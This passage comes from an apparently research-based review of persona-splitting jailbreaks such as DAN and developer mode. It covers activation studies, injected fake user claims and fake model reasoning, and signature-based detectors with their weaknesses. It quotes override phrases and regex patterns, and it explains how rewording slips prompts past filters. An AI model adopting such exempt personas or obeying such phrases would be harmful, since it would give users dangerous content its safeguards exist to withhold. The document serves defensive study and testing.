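The Falcon-Mamba figures come from edits at a single layer. Strengthening refusal at several layers lowered the attack success rate to 30.0%, compared with 38.0% in the table. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the problem with this kind of role-play is the injected persona rather than weak refusal, and that a defence needs both changes.

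The 79.5% rate is far above the 10.5% of plain harmful requests that Falcon-Mamba gave harmful answers to in another test. If the persona direction captured everything the role-play added, removing it should have brought the rate down towards 10.5%. Removing it barely changed the rate, so the direction probably captures only part of what the prompt does.

How separate persona and refusal look also depends on where in the model they are measured. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. In that total, the cosine between the persona and refusal directions was between 0.52 and 0.76 for Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so they overlapped heavily. In the output that a layer's attention part added, it was between −0.11 and 0.17. When the researchers applied the combined change using directions from the residual stream, the AIM-style attack on Mistral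 succeeded every time, apparently because removing the persona also cancelled the push towards refusal.

The fix doesn't generalise well. It failed on two models with other designs, RWKV-6 and Zamba2-7B, and only reduced the DAN-style prompt's success rate on Mistral from 86.0% to 51.0%. The results are good evidence that a persona prompt can do more than weaken refusal, but they don't establish that one persona direction works the same way in every model.

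### Moving away from the assistant

Another approach is to measure how far a prompt moves the model from its default character. *The Assistant Axis* describes an experiment in which three open models played 275 characters and answered the same 240 questions in each role. Subtracting the average activations for the characters from the average for the ordinary assistant gives a direction with the assistant near one end and characters such as ghosts and bards towards the other.

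One test used 1,100 pairs of a persona and a harmful question, with personas from Shah and colleagues' persona-modulation dataset. Depending on the model, the questions got harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time without a persona and 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with one. Pushing the model's activations towards the assistant persona reduced harmful answers considerably. Often the model still discussed the topic in a harmless way instead of refusing. For example, it answered a question about disrupting polluting businesses by discussing boycotts.

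Constant pushing can affect ordinary answers too, so the researchers developed activation capping, which acts only when the model strays too far. For an activation *h*, the assistant direction *v* and a threshold τ, they replace *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

The minimum is 0 when ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is above the threshold τ, so the formula changes *h* only when ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is below τ, adding enough of *v* to bring it back up to τ. Applying this to a band of layers in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no loss of performance on four tests of ordinary ability, though around two fifths of the harmful answers remained.

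Distance from the assistant explains only part of the effect. In a separate test on Qwen, the researchers assigned a character in one turn and asked a harmful question in the next. Answers that began near the assistant end very rarely led to harm, and harm became more common with distance, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers. So leaving the default character seems to make harmful behaviour possible, and the new character's traits affect whether it happens. An alter ego defined by having no rules would presumably be closer to the demon than to the angel.

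### Who seems to be speaking

A persona-splitting prompt also contains claims about who is talking and with what authority. Ye and colleagues had already shown that a model can identify a speaker by style. They then found that models also respond to claims like these, even when the chat markers contradict them. They wrote 212 introductions to the same malicious command and hid each version in a web page that an AI agent had to summarise. They then ranked the introductions by how strongly the model represented the command as the user's. Introductions that simply stated that the next text came from the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5%.

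The researchers also tested whether a false claim has to be believable, and found that this mattered far less than whether it sounded like the model's own reasoning. Their main attack adds text that imitates the model's private reasoning and concludes that the request is allowed. It succeeded 63% of the time with a sensible-looking justification and 60% of the time with an absurd one, such as the colour of the user's shirt. When the researchers reworded the text so that it no longer sounded like the model's reasoning, success fell from 61% to 10%.

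This may help explain why the split-mode prompt that 0DIN reported could work on models other than ChatGPT, even though it tells them to simulate ChatGPT's developer mode. The comparison is loose, however, because none of these experiments used an alter ego. Ye and colleagues studied text that imitates a speaker with more authority, such as web page text that imitates the user, or text that imitates the model's own reasoning. Developer-mode prompts resemble this because they borrow the developer's authority, but DAN mostly doesn't, since he is a new character in the assistant's own turn.

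### Whether splitting adds anything

These studies concern personas or false speakers in general, and none isolates the effect of splitting by comparing a lone character with the same character presented alongside the rule-bound assistant. Chowdhury and colleagues used single professional roles, and *The Assistant Axis* used single characters. Bosco and Srinivasan compared whole attack prompts with and without changes to the activations. The older comparison in *Don't Listen To Me* found little difference between simulated AIs and role play, but the prompts in those categories differed in many other ways.

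The dual-answer format could plausibly help an attacker when a model has a strong tendency to refuse. The model can refuse under the assistant's label, and the alter ego's label then starts a new passage in which a different voice is expected. Wei and colleagues describe a 2023 jailbreak that worked somewhat like this. It first asked for a rant in favour of OpenAI's content policies, then supplied a line that dismissed the rant and moved on to the forbidden answer.

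The same theory can also support the opposite argument. Wei and colleagues hold that once a response is under way, text prediction favours continuing it over abruptly reversing it. That should apply to refusals too, so an opening refusal could make the second answer more cautious. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how completely the new label resets the model's predictions. Chowdhury and colleagues' measurements can't settle this because they stop where the assistant's turn begins, before any second label appears.

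Models can refuse and comply in one reply. When Bosco and Srinivasan strengthened refusal in Falcon-Mamba during the DAN-style attack, 169 of 200 replies opened with a disclaimer, compared with 13 before the change. In 28 of those 169, the model then visibly switched to helping. The researchers think the persona, still in the prompt, steers the reply back toward compliance as the model writes. Because the model's activations had been altered and the prompt didn't have to ask for two answers, these replies don't show that a dual-answer format makes the pattern more common.

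Mixed replies also make success rates harder to trust. Bosco and Srinivasan removed the refusal direction from RWKV-6 and scored its answers in two ways. A check for refusal phrases in the first 200 characters gave a success rate of 28.3%. A model that read the whole reply gave 54.7%, largely because many answers apologised first and then either complied or became repetitive. Scoring dual answers by their openings could miss most of the harm.

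A test of whether splitting matters would have to keep the character, the exemption claim and the questions the same, and vary only whether the assistant also answers and in what order. It would also need a version with two labelled speakers and no exemption claim, because otherwise an effect of the layout could be mistaken for an effect of the alter ego.

### How often persona prompts still work

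Success rates on recent models vary widely. The 2025 OpenAI models that Ye and colleagues attacked (o4-mini, gpt-oss and GPT-5) are at the low end, with rates of 0% to 4% for standard jailbreaks. OpenAI's figures don't separate persona prompts from other attacks, so a low average could hide a weakness to personas. For example, if a tenth of the test prompts used personas and 30% of those worked, they would add only 3 percentage points to the overall success rate.

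The high figures come from open models, most of them smaller or older. *The Assistant Axis* reports 65.3% to 88.5% for Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, both from 2024, and Qwen 3 32B, from 2025. Its prompts put a purpose-written character in the system message, which ordinary chatbot users usually can't edit, so the results don't show whether pasting DAN into a chat would work today. Qwen3-14B, also from 2025, refused 99.4% of one set of harmful requests when they were plain, but it refused none of the harmful requests in Chowdhury and colleagues' four wrappers. None of these studies gives a rate for DAN, AIM or a dual-answer prompt on a leading model released in 2026.

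A model's age and size don't fully explain how well it resists persona prompts. The AIM-style prompt that succeeded 97% of the time on Mistral-7B succeeded only 1% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, which Bosco and Srinivasan describe as more heavily safety-tuned. Yet Chowdhury and colleagues' professional personas cut the same Llama model's refusal rate on one test set from 87.9% to between 0.8% and 13.3%, depending on the wrapper. The two studies used different methods, and an answer that isn't a refusal isn't always harmful. Still, the contrast suggests that a model can resist a famous persona prompt but have little resistance to a less familiar one.

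## Textual signatures and the rules that match them

Many people who shared persona-splitting prompts in 2023 had adapted someone else's, so the same phrases recur. A signature is a word, phrase or layout that recurs in known attacks, and a rule-based filter can search for it without interpreting the prompt. The useful signatures for persona splitting fall into five families: a named alter ego, an exemption claim, a declared mode, labels for two answers, and enforcement language.

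### Five families

The most recognisable kind of signature is a name combined with a stock phrase about what the character can do, such as "do anything now". Shen and colleagues found many such names among the distinctive keywords of their clusters, including Dude, Anarchy, AlphaBreak, BetterDAN and AntiGPT. A name suggests that the prompt sets up a second identity, but it is weak evidence alone, since "dude" appears in many harmless messages. The phrase is more specific, because few people write that a character can do anything now unless they are attempting a jailbreak or discussing DAN.

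A claim that the character is exempt from the rules is better evidence, because it separates persona splitting from ordinary role-play. The typical DAN prompt says that the character has "broken free" of the usual confines of AI and doesn't have to follow the rules set for it. Other writers use adjectives such as "amoral", "unfiltered" and "uncensored" for the character. This family is also the hardest to list in full, because writers can phrase the exemption in so many ways.

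Exemption claims often mention whoever made the rules. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, 2025) extracted the most common keywords from jailbreak prompts and ordinary prompts. "ChatGPT" appeared in both lists, but "OpenAI" was more typical of the jailbreaks, some of which also referred to ethics. The researchers suggest that a detector could measure how much of a prompt is about the model's developer and the developer's aims.

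A prompt that declares a mode often words it like a status message, such as "Developer Mode enabled", and may not contain a character's name for a filter to find.

The writer of a persona-splitting prompt may use labels to lay out the two answers. They may put each speaker's name in square brackets or before a colon, or ask the model to answer in a first way and a "second way". These labels show how the writer wants the output divided, and they can reappear in the model's reply.

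Enforcement language consists of instructions to "stay in character" or threats of a penalty. In the typical DAN prompt, the character starts with 10 tokens (meaning points, not pieces of text) and loses five for each refusal. The documentation of garak, a free tool for testing language models, gives an example in which the character starts with 25 and loses four. The numbers vary more than the wording around them. This is the weakest family of signatures, because people who play text adventures with a chatbot also ask it to stay in character.

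Some families are more common than others. When Hawkins and colleagues labelled jailbreak prompts by type, they used "character role play" 112 times, the three privilege-escalation labels 94 times in total, and "contrastive", for prompts that request several responses to compare, 22 times. A prompt could have several labels, and many role-play prompts don't split a persona. Still, a filter that looked only for paired answers would probably miss most persona-splitting attacks.

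### Finding signatures in a collection

Shen and colleagues extracted keywords from each of their 11 largest clusters with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which multiplies a term's frequency in a text by log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of texts in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the term. The score is high for a term that one text uses often and few others use, and zero for a term that every text contains.

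All ten top keywords for the "Advanced" cluster are pieces of one phrase, "ChatGPT developer mode enabled". The "Basic" cluster's keywords are more varied. They include "dan", "dude" and "anything", which come from names and the capability formula, and "character" and "tokens", which probably come from the enforcement language.

Not every keyword would make a good signature. The lists for other clusters include "user", "response", "like" and "write", and a filter that looked for those would flag a large share of ordinary messages. TF-IDF finds terms that distinguish some texts in a collection from the rest, not from everything else that people type into a chatbot, so someone still has to check the candidates against harmless prompts.

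The researchers also looked for longer phrases shared by the prompts. In each cluster, they picked the prompt closest overall to the others, removed the punctuation, and measured how often each of its phrases occurred in the rest of the cluster. In the "Basic" cluster, the most widely shared phrases are claims that DAN needn't follow the rules. People who rewrote DAN evidently tended to keep these claims, so they are good phrases to look for when detecting copies, though not prompts written from scratch.

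Length is another possible signature. The average jailbreak prompt in the collection had 555 tokens, 1.5 times as many as the average regular prompt. Jailbreak prompts also grew longer over 2023, peaking in June, September and November, when OpenAI released updated models with stronger safeguards.

But length alone is a poor test. A ratio of 1.5 puts the average regular prompt at about 370 tokens, and one of the large jailbreak clusters, whose keywords include "anarchy" and "alphabreak", averaged only 328. The regular prompts in this comparison were also ones people had thought worth sharing. Everyday questions are usually much shorter, so a length filter would separate them from jailbreaks more easily, but it would also flag anyone who pasted in a long document.

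### From signature to match

The simplest way to use a signature is exact string matching. The filter converts the prompt to lower case, so that capitals don't matter, and searches for the listed string. The signature "developer mode enabled" matches only that exact sequence of characters, so the filter misses "developer mode is enabled", which means the same thing.

A regular expression describes a set of strings instead of one. OWASP's *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention*, a guide from a non-profit organisation that works on software security, includes this sample pattern:

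`you\s+are\s+now\s+(in\s+)?developer\s+mode`

Here `\s+` stands for one or more spaces or line breaks, and the question mark makes the bracketed "in" optional, so the pattern matches both "you are now in developer mode" and "you are now developer mode". It doesn't match "ChatGPT with Developer Mode enabled", which Shen and colleagues quote from the "Advanced" cluster. The OWASP guide offers the pattern as an example for programmers, not as a complete filter.

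Regular expressions are particularly useful when versions of a jailbreak differ only in a detail. The pattern `\d+ tokens` matches any whole number followed by the word "tokens", so it covers both versions of the penalty system described above. It also matches a programmer's question about a model with a limit of 8192 tokens. Making a pattern more general nearly always adds false positives like this one, and whoever writes the rule has to decide how many to accept.

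Another method compares the whole prompt with known attacks by edit distance, the same measure that Shen and colleagues used to find clusters. The filter stores a set of known prompts and converts each one's distance from the new prompt into a similarity, for example

similarity = 1 − distance / length of the longer text

and flags the prompt if its similarity to any stored attack is above a threshold. Suppose a stored prompt has 2,000 characters, and a user changes 100 of them without altering the length. The similarity is 1 − 100/2,000, or 0.95. If the user also adds a forbidden question of 200 characters at the end, the distance rises to about 300 and the length to 2,200, which gives 0.86. A threshold of 0.8 would catch both.

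This method doesn't require anyone to choose phrases, and it is less likely than string matching to flag an article that quotes an attack. If a 10,000-character article contains the original prompt word for word, the similarity is only 0.2. However, an attacker's prompt can also fall below the threshold if it contains a lot of other text. The comparison is also slow. The standard algorithm takes about four million steps to compare two texts of 2,000 characters, so checking one message against 1,405 stored prompts of that length would take more than five billion steps. An operator would first need a quicker test to narrow down the candidates.

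### Adding up the evidence

Most signatures are too weak to justify blocking a prompt by themselves, so a filter can give each one a weight, add up the weights of those it finds, and act when the total reaches a threshold. A toy version for persona splitting might use the formula

*S* = 2*a* + 3*e* + 3*l* + *p*

where *a* is 1 if the prompt contains a signature of an alter ego, and 0 otherwise. In the same way, *e* stands for an exemption claim, *l* for labels for two answers, and *p* for enforcement language. A declared mode counts as an alter ego here. Each family counts only once, so that a prompt doesn't gain points by repeating itself. The scorer flags any prompt with *S* of at least 5.

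The table applies it to two descriptions of attacks and two harmless requests, assuming that the scorer recognises every signature that is present.

| Prompt | Alter ego (2) | Exemption claim (3) | Two labelled answers (3) | Enforcement (1) | Total | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic dual-answer prompt: an exempt character answers beside the assistant and loses points for refusing | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | Yes |
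| Exempt character who replaces the assistant, with no penalties | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| Request for the same advice in a formal voice and a casual voice, each labelled | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | No |
| The same request, with the casual voice given to a character called Dave | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | Yes |

The scorer handles the classic prompt and the plain request for two voices correctly. It wrongly flags Dave because it adds up evidence that the definition treats as separate requirements. An alter ego and two labels are enough to reach the threshold, even though nobody claimed that Dave was exempt from anything.

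Raising the threshold to 6 would clear Dave, but it would also clear the exempt character who replaces the assistant. A better fix is to require an exemption claim and at least one other heavily weighted signature. This flags both attacks and neither harmless request. But the whole filter would then depend on recognising exemption claims, so a single unfamiliar wording would let an attack through.

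The weight for each term can be learned from labelled examples. Hawkins and colleagues did this with logistic regression, which took TF-IDF scores as input and converted their weighted sum into a probability. It caught 84.8% of jailbreaks on average over 30 random splits of the data. A method that combines many decision trees caught 95.7% with the same input. These figures mainly show how well word counts recognise variants of known attacks. Much of the data came from Shen and colleagues' collection, which has many near-copies, so a random split will often put one version of a prompt in the training set and another in the test set.

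A scored rule can also work without adding up scores. *Detection*, from the log-analysis software company Splunk, describes an experimental rule for finding jailbreak attempts against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. The rule runs hourly on exported records of users' prompts, so it alerts security staff after an attempt rather than blocking it.

The rule first discards every prompt that doesn't contain at least one of six strings, including "act as", "pretend you are" and "bypass". It then tries a list of patterns in order and takes its score from the first match. "Pretend you are" followed later by "amoral" scores 4, and "act as" followed by "entities" scores 3. Any mention of "ignore", "bypass" or "override" also scores 3, while "rules" followed by an equals sign scores 4. Any remaining prompt scores 1, and the rule flags prompts that score 2 or more.

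A request to "act as my interview coach" therefore scores 1 and sensibly goes unflagged, but a question about how to ignore blank cells in a spreadsheet scores 3. The rule should also flag the typical DAN prompt that Shen and colleagues reproduce, because that prompt says DAN can "bypass" OpenAI's policy. The word "bypass" is enough for a match, and the character doesn't affect the result. The rule stops at the first match, so a prompt with an amoral persona and an order to override the rules scores 4, the same as one with the persona alone.

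### Signatures in the answer

All of these examples look for signatures in the prompt, which can show that someone attempted an attack. A filter or testing tool can also check the model's answer for signatures, which are evidence of how the model responded. This is easy with persona-splitting prompts because many of them tell the model to start the alter ego's answer with a fixed label. If the label appears, the model has followed at least that instruction.

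garak works this way. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes the tool, whose name stands for "Generative AI Red-teaming & Assessment Kit". Developers use it to look for weaknesses in a model, so it is a testing tool and not a live filter. Its probes send attack prompts to the model, and its detectors examine the replies and report how often the model failed.

The garak detector for DAN checks a reply for three strings: "[DAN]", "DAN:" and "DAN Mode enabled". Similar detectors look for "ANTI-DAN:", "DUDE:" and "STAN:", or for a developer-mode label with an open padlock symbol. Another looks for "successfully jailbr", truncated to match different endings.

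A match on any of these strings shows that the reply contains the label, but not that it contains forbidden information. The DAN detector therefore wrongly records a hit when the model writes "[DAN]" and then declines to help, and wrongly records a pass when the model gives the forbidden answer without the label.

Some of garak's DAN probes also use a detector that looks for refusals and counts a reply as a hit if it finds none. The table shows how this detector's mistakes differ, assuming that the detector recognises every refusal, wherever it comes in the reply.

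| The model's reply | Gives forbidden answer? | DAN detector | Refusal detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal without a label | No | Pass | Pass |
| Refusal labelled "[DAN]" | No | Hit | Pass |
| Forbidden answer labelled "[DAN]" | Yes | Hit | Hit |
| Forbidden answer without a label | Yes | Pass | Hit |
| Refusal as ChatGPT, then forbidden answer labelled "[DAN]" | Yes | Hit | Pass |
| Unlabelled nonsense | No | Pass | Hit |

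The dual-answer reply is hard for the refusal detector to classify because it contains a real refusal. The DAN detector classifies it correctly, but would give the same result if both halves had refused.

Whether a labelled refusal counts as an error depends on what the test is for. The stated goal of these probes is to make the model disregard its system prompt, and the detector's description of a hit is only a "possible jailbreak". A model that answers as DAN has accepted the new character to some extent, even if it then declines the request. Still, it would be a mistake to report the hit rate as an attack success rate.

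Missed answers are harder to defend. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* acknowledges that some successful attacks lack the expected marker and that the detector doesn't currently cover them. The document ranks detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It warns, however, that the score may not mean much for detectors that only match strings. Such a detector can work exactly as intended and still have a low F1 because the test set includes attacks without the string.

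One of garak's own probes illustrates the problem. It uses an automated method, AutoDAN, to generate attack prompts, and its default target is a reply that begins with "Sure, here is", but its main detector looks for DAN labels. That detector would miss even a completely successful attack unless the generated prompt also happened to ask for the label. The probe's additional refusal detector should catch such an attack.

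Short strings can also match by accident. String detectors in garak ignore case by default and accept a match inside a longer word, so "DAN:" matches a play script with a speaker labelled "Jordan:", and "STAN:" matches a list with an entry for "Pakistan:". This matters little in a test where every prompt is a known attack, but in a live output filter, where nearly every reply is harmless, accidental matches could easily outnumber real ones.

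garak's default scan leaves out all seven of its numbered DAN prompts, from version 6.0 to 11.0, along with DUDE, STAN and developer mode. It still includes a probe that tries different combinations of parts of DAN 11.0, a set of ready-made AutoDAN prompts, and a selection from about 700 prompts that people have shared online. For that last group, the refusal detector is the main one, since no single label would cover them all.

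### Rules in other open tools

A rule can also measure a general property of the text instead of looking for particular words. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* describes two such checks in NeMo Guardrails, a free library for adding filters to chatbots. Both use perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Random characters have much higher perplexity than ordinary prose. NeMo Guardrails calculates perplexity with GPT-2 Large, an old and fairly small model.

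One check flags prompts with very high perplexity at the beginning or end. It targets attacks that add a machine-generated string of near-gibberish, and it caught 49 of 50 of those with a false positive rate of 0.04%. It would probably miss DAN, because DAN's text is fluent English throughout.

The other check divides the prompt's length by its perplexity and flags results above 89.79. For example, a hypothetical prompt with a length of 3,000 and a perplexity of 20 scores 150, while a question with a length of 60 and a perplexity of 30 scores 2. Long, fluent prompts score high, so this check suits the DAN family better. In NVIDIA's data, the median score was 47.32 for jailbreaks and 2.40 for other prompts.

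The check caught only 31.19% of jailbreaks, with a false positive rate of 7.44%. It missed most of them because its default threshold is the average jailbreak score, which a few extremely high scores pull well above the median. If 100 of a day's 10,000 prompts were jailbreaks, the check would flag nearly 770 prompts, of which about 31, or 4%, would be jailbreaks. NVIDIA found that some of the false positives were mislabelled and that many others resembled system prompts, so the check may do better on a chatbot that only gets simple questions. It also produces more false alarms on code and non-English text.

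The perplexity checks are much slower than a typical rule because a language model has to read each prompt. In the faster of NVIDIA's two set-ups, they took an average of 115 milliseconds with a graphics processor and about two seconds without one, on prompts of 5 to 2,048 tokens. If the server that runs the checks stops responding, NeMo Guardrails lets every prompt through without telling the user. The failure appears in a log, but an operator who doesn't monitor the log may not notice that the checks have stopped.

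Other tools use wording more directly. PyRIT, Microsoft's open tool for testing AI systems, includes a scorer that checks whether a given string is present. NOVA lets users write rules whose conditions can include exact phrases, regular expressions, a meaning that the prompt should resemble, and a question about the prompt for a language model to answer. A final line sets which combination of conditions counts as a match. In the sample rule in Nova-Hunting's *Nova Rules Collection*, any one of these conditions is enough. A rule could instead require several at once, as the stricter version of the toy scorer would.

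Vigil's *Security scanner for LLM prompts* describes a tool that runs several kinds of detector side by side. In its sample output for the prompt "Ignore previous instructions", the rule-based detector names the rule that matched and gives its category as "Instruction Bypass". The trained classifier gives the label "INJECTION" and a score of 0.993, but doesn't show which words led to that result. Vigil's rules use the format of YARA, a program that security analysts have long used to identify malicious software, so many analysts can already read and write them.

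A readable rule is easy to correct. If it flags a harmless message, an analyst can find the phrase responsible and narrow the pattern. When a new prompt starts to spread, the analyst can add its label or slogan the same day, without collecting training examples. String matching also takes very little computation. An ordinary processor can search a prompt for thousands of phrases in a fraction of the time a language model needs to read it, so an operator can check every prompt and answer, and save slower detectors for the doubtful ones.

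Vigil's documentation recommends signatures as one layer that can catch common, documented attacks, and says the tool shouldn't be anyone's only defence. In Help Net Security's *Vigil*, the tool's creator, Adam M. Swanda, said he saw it more as a demonstration of what was possible than as something he expected people to use directly in production.

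## Why rewording defeats fixed signatures

Signatures work because people copy. Someone who rewrites an old persona-splitting prompt thoroughly may produce a text that matches no rule on a filter's list but asks the model for exactly the same thing. The argument that this will nearly always be possible has four premises:

- A rule responds to the surface of a text, meaning its characters, words and layout.
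- A jailbreak works through its meaning, because the model acts on what the prompt asks for.
- Many different surfaces can express one meaning.
- A finite list of rules covers only some of those surfaces.

If all four premises are true, most possible ways of writing an attack will get past the list. The premises about meaning and finite lists need some qualification.

### One request in two wordings

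A harmless example shows how little two versions of a request can have in common. A word trigram is a sequence of three consecutive words, and software can compare two texts by counting the trigrams they share. Here are two requests:

- "Reply once as Alma and once as Bruno, and put the name before each reply"
- "Give me two replies, each headed by its speaker, Alma first and Bruno second"

Both versions ask for two labelled answers from the same two characters. The Reply version has 15 words and therefore 13 trigrams, starting with "reply once as" and "once as Alma". The Give version has 14 words and 12 trigrams. They share no trigrams, and not even a pair of consecutive words. The only words they share are "Alma", "Bruno", "and" and "each", and a writer could easily change the names.

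A common measure of overlap divides the number of shared trigrams by the number of different trigrams in the two texts together:

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

For these two requests, *J* is 0. Replacing only "put" with "write" in the Reply version changes three trigrams and leaves ten unchanged, so *J* = 10/16, or about 0.63. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would catch this light edit but miss the full rewording.

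### What a finite list can cover

The main difficulty is covering the rewordings without flagging harmless texts, rather than the number of rules. A single regular expression such as `\d+ tokens` matches infinitely many strings, and a pattern that matches every text would catch every attack. But a pattern loose enough to match both requests above, such as two names and some form of "reply", would also match a complaint that Alma and Bruno haven't replied to an invitation.

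How quickly rewording defeats a list of signatures also depends on what the list stores. Suppose an attack makes four points, and a writer can phrase each in ten ways and put them in any order. That gives 10⁴ × 24, or 240,000 versions. A filter that compares whole prompts might need many stored examples to cover them, but a filter that matches phrases would need only 40 patterns. Phrase matching fails when a writer finds an unlisted way to claim an exemption, and so does the stricter toy scorer.

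In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, Corll (2026) tested a set of 75 hand-written patterns on 524 texts in four languages, including 248 attacks. Most of the eight attack categories were forms of prompt injection, but one was role-play jailbreaks. The patterns caught only 14.1% of the attacks. Their reported precision was 99.2%, which is hard to reconcile with a test set of this size, because 35 correct matches and one false alarm would give 97.2%. Still, the patterns evidently produced few false alarms.

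Corll also trained a simple classifier on fragments of three to five characters. It caught 96.0% of the attacks with 88.5% precision. The classifier still relies on surface text, but it can combine weak evidence from up to 15,000 fragments, far more than anyone would write rules for. So a surface method can have high recall, at least when new attacks resemble the training examples. According to Corll, attacks reworded to remove the telltale fragments remain an open problem.

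Other trained detectors depend on wording too. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that a TF-IDF detector for jailbroken answers had mostly learned the style of instructions. Phrases such as "start by" raised an answer's score, and the detector could miss harmful answers that weren't written as steps. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that one trained defence caught 97.2% of attempts to remove a model's constraints, but 53.4% of direct requests succeeded. The attempts to remove constraints contained typical trigger words and the direct requests didn't, but these were also different kinds of attack, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

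This argument is about what a person can do by rewriting a prompt, not how many real attacks get past a list. Even if a list lacks most possible wordings of an attack, it can still catch most attempts if nearly everyone pastes in a famous prompt.

### GPT-3.5 in 2023

Shen and colleagues ran their prompts on three dated snapshots of GPT-3.5, which came close to a natural experiment. They used 55 prompts from the 11 largest clusters and 129 from smaller ones. The table shows the attack success rates.

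| Prompts | March 2023 | June 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden questions without a jailbreak | 0.410 | 0.413 | 0.416 |
| Large clusters, average | 0.685 | 0.671 | 0.103 |
| Large clusters, best prompt | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.477 |
| Smaller clusters, average | 0.644 | 0.614 | 0.162 |
| Smaller clusters, best prompt | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.867 |

The model had started to refuse questions that came with a known jailbreak. It hadn't become stricter about the questions themselves, since the rate for plain questions barely changed. By November, adding a well-known jailbreak prompt made the model less likely to answer than asking the question alone.

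The researchers then put harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 equals, into the prompts that no longer worked, and the model refused those as well. They inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts. OpenAI did not confirm this. The researchers had reported their findings to OpenAI and four other organisations, but when they submitted the paper, only LMSYS, the group behind the open model Vicuna, had acknowledged the findings.

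Slight rewording restored much of the prompts' success. The highest success rate for any prompt rose from 0.477 to between 0.517 and 0.857, depending on the kind and amount of rewording. The average rose from 0.103 to between 0.269 and 0.388. Not every attempt helped, but fewer than ten attempts were usually enough to beat a prompt's original rate.

This suggests that the safeguard, whatever it was, depended partly on wording. But even the highest average, 0.388, recovered only about half of the fall since June and was slightly below the rate for plain questions. Across the whole set of questions, a typical reworded prompt worked no better than using no jailbreak. The result could differ for the most dangerous requests alone.

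The experiment can't show what the safeguard was. Either a separate filter that recognised known prompts or training the model itself to refuse them would explain the results, including the refusals of 1 + 1. The November version may also have differed from the June one in other ways.

The researchers tested the reworded prompts only on the November version, so the results also don't show whether rewording helped the prompts avoid the safeguard or changed how persuasive they were. Testing them on the June version, which lacked the new safeguard, would have shown how much the rewording changed their persuasiveness. Asking for 1 + 1 inside the reworded prompts would also have helped, since an answer would suggest that the safeguard no longer recognised them.

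### Whether an attack needs its original words

Rewording an attack can weaken it, but the argument from paraphrase assumes that an attacker can avoid this. A language model processes tokens, and two prompts that mean the same thing to a person can affect it differently. For example, when Ye and colleagues changed the style of their imitation of a model's reasoning, it lost most of its effect. If an attack works only with certain wording, a filter can look for that wording.

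Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence for this objection in *GuardrailAgent*. They built a filter whose input check compares a prompt with about 2,400 stored jailbreaks and, if it finds no match, with descriptions of known strategies. They then reworded 1,440 jailbreak prompts to get past the comparison with stored prompts and tested them against the filter and ChatGLM3-6B, an older open model.

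Of the reworded prompts, 232 (16.1%) passed the comparison, 48 (3.3%) passed the whole input check, and 20 (1.4%) produced a harmful answer. Of the original prompts, 6.9% passed the input check and 4.9% produced a harmful answer. So rewording to avoid one part of the filter made the attack less successful overall.

Part of this fall happened because the rest of the input check caught more of the reworded prompts. The reworded prompts that passed the check also succeeded less often, 42% of the time compared with about 71% for the originals that passed. Chang and colleagues suggest that the rewording may have removed cues that made the prompts effective. The comparison is only suggestive, because the 42% figure comes from just 48 prompts and the prompts that pass a filter aren't a random sample. The rewording was also automatic and aimed at the filter, and a person might preserve more of what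 makes a prompt work.

Shen and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, though less clearly. The average success rate was 0.388 when they altered 5% of the words and 0.279 when they altered 10%. However, the 10% change produced the highest rate for a single prompt, 0.857. Rewording evidently makes some prompts less effective but leaves others working.

The objection is partly true of persona splitting by definition, because the prompt has to include an exemption claim. But many different sentences can make that claim. The requirement therefore helps a detector that can recognise the claim in unfamiliar words much more than one that matches a list of known phrases.

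A famous name like DAN could be an exception. Recent web text presumably includes descriptions of DAN, so a model trained on it may adopt the character from the name with little further description. But developers also know about DAN and can train a model to refuse the prompt. The November 2023 results suggest that a prompt's fame can eventually work against the attacker.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

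Few recent studies change only the wording of attacks and then measure how many a detector still catches. Maiorano (2026) comes closest in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, which tested a filter of eight regular expressions, including ones for DAN and developer mode. The filter had stopped all six jailbreak prompts in a small fixed set but blocked only 4 of 20 in a broader one. When a language model wrote five new versions of each of those 20, the filter blocked 5 of the 100.

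The drop from 20% to 5% was expected because the new versions were meant to avoid the original trigger words. The size of the drop is also uncertain with so few prompts. The 95% confidence intervals are 8% to 42% before rewording and 2% to 11% after. Maiorano checked only a small sample of the new versions to see whether they kept the attack's intent. Most of the targets were simple programs standing in for chatbots, so the test measured the filter, not whether the reworded prompts would have worked on a model.

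One target had a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the same patterns, and Maiorano found no additional blocking. But the test identified a block by a fixed refusal phrase or an error code. If Gemini refused in other words, the test would apparently have counted the prompt as unblocked, just as the filter misses reworded prompts.

Other studies report larger drops in detection, but they change more than the wording. *DecipherGuard* (2025) measured detection of 1,879 unsafe prompts before and after applying ten jailbreak techniques. Chang and colleagues tested Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, on fixed persona templates and on WildJailbreak, a varied collection of jailbreak prompts. The table compares these results with those of the two rewording tests.

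| Detector | Caught before the change | Caught after the change | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight patterns (Maiorano) | 20% | 5% | Wording |
| GuardrailAgent input check (Chang and colleagues) | 93.1% | 96.7% | Wording |
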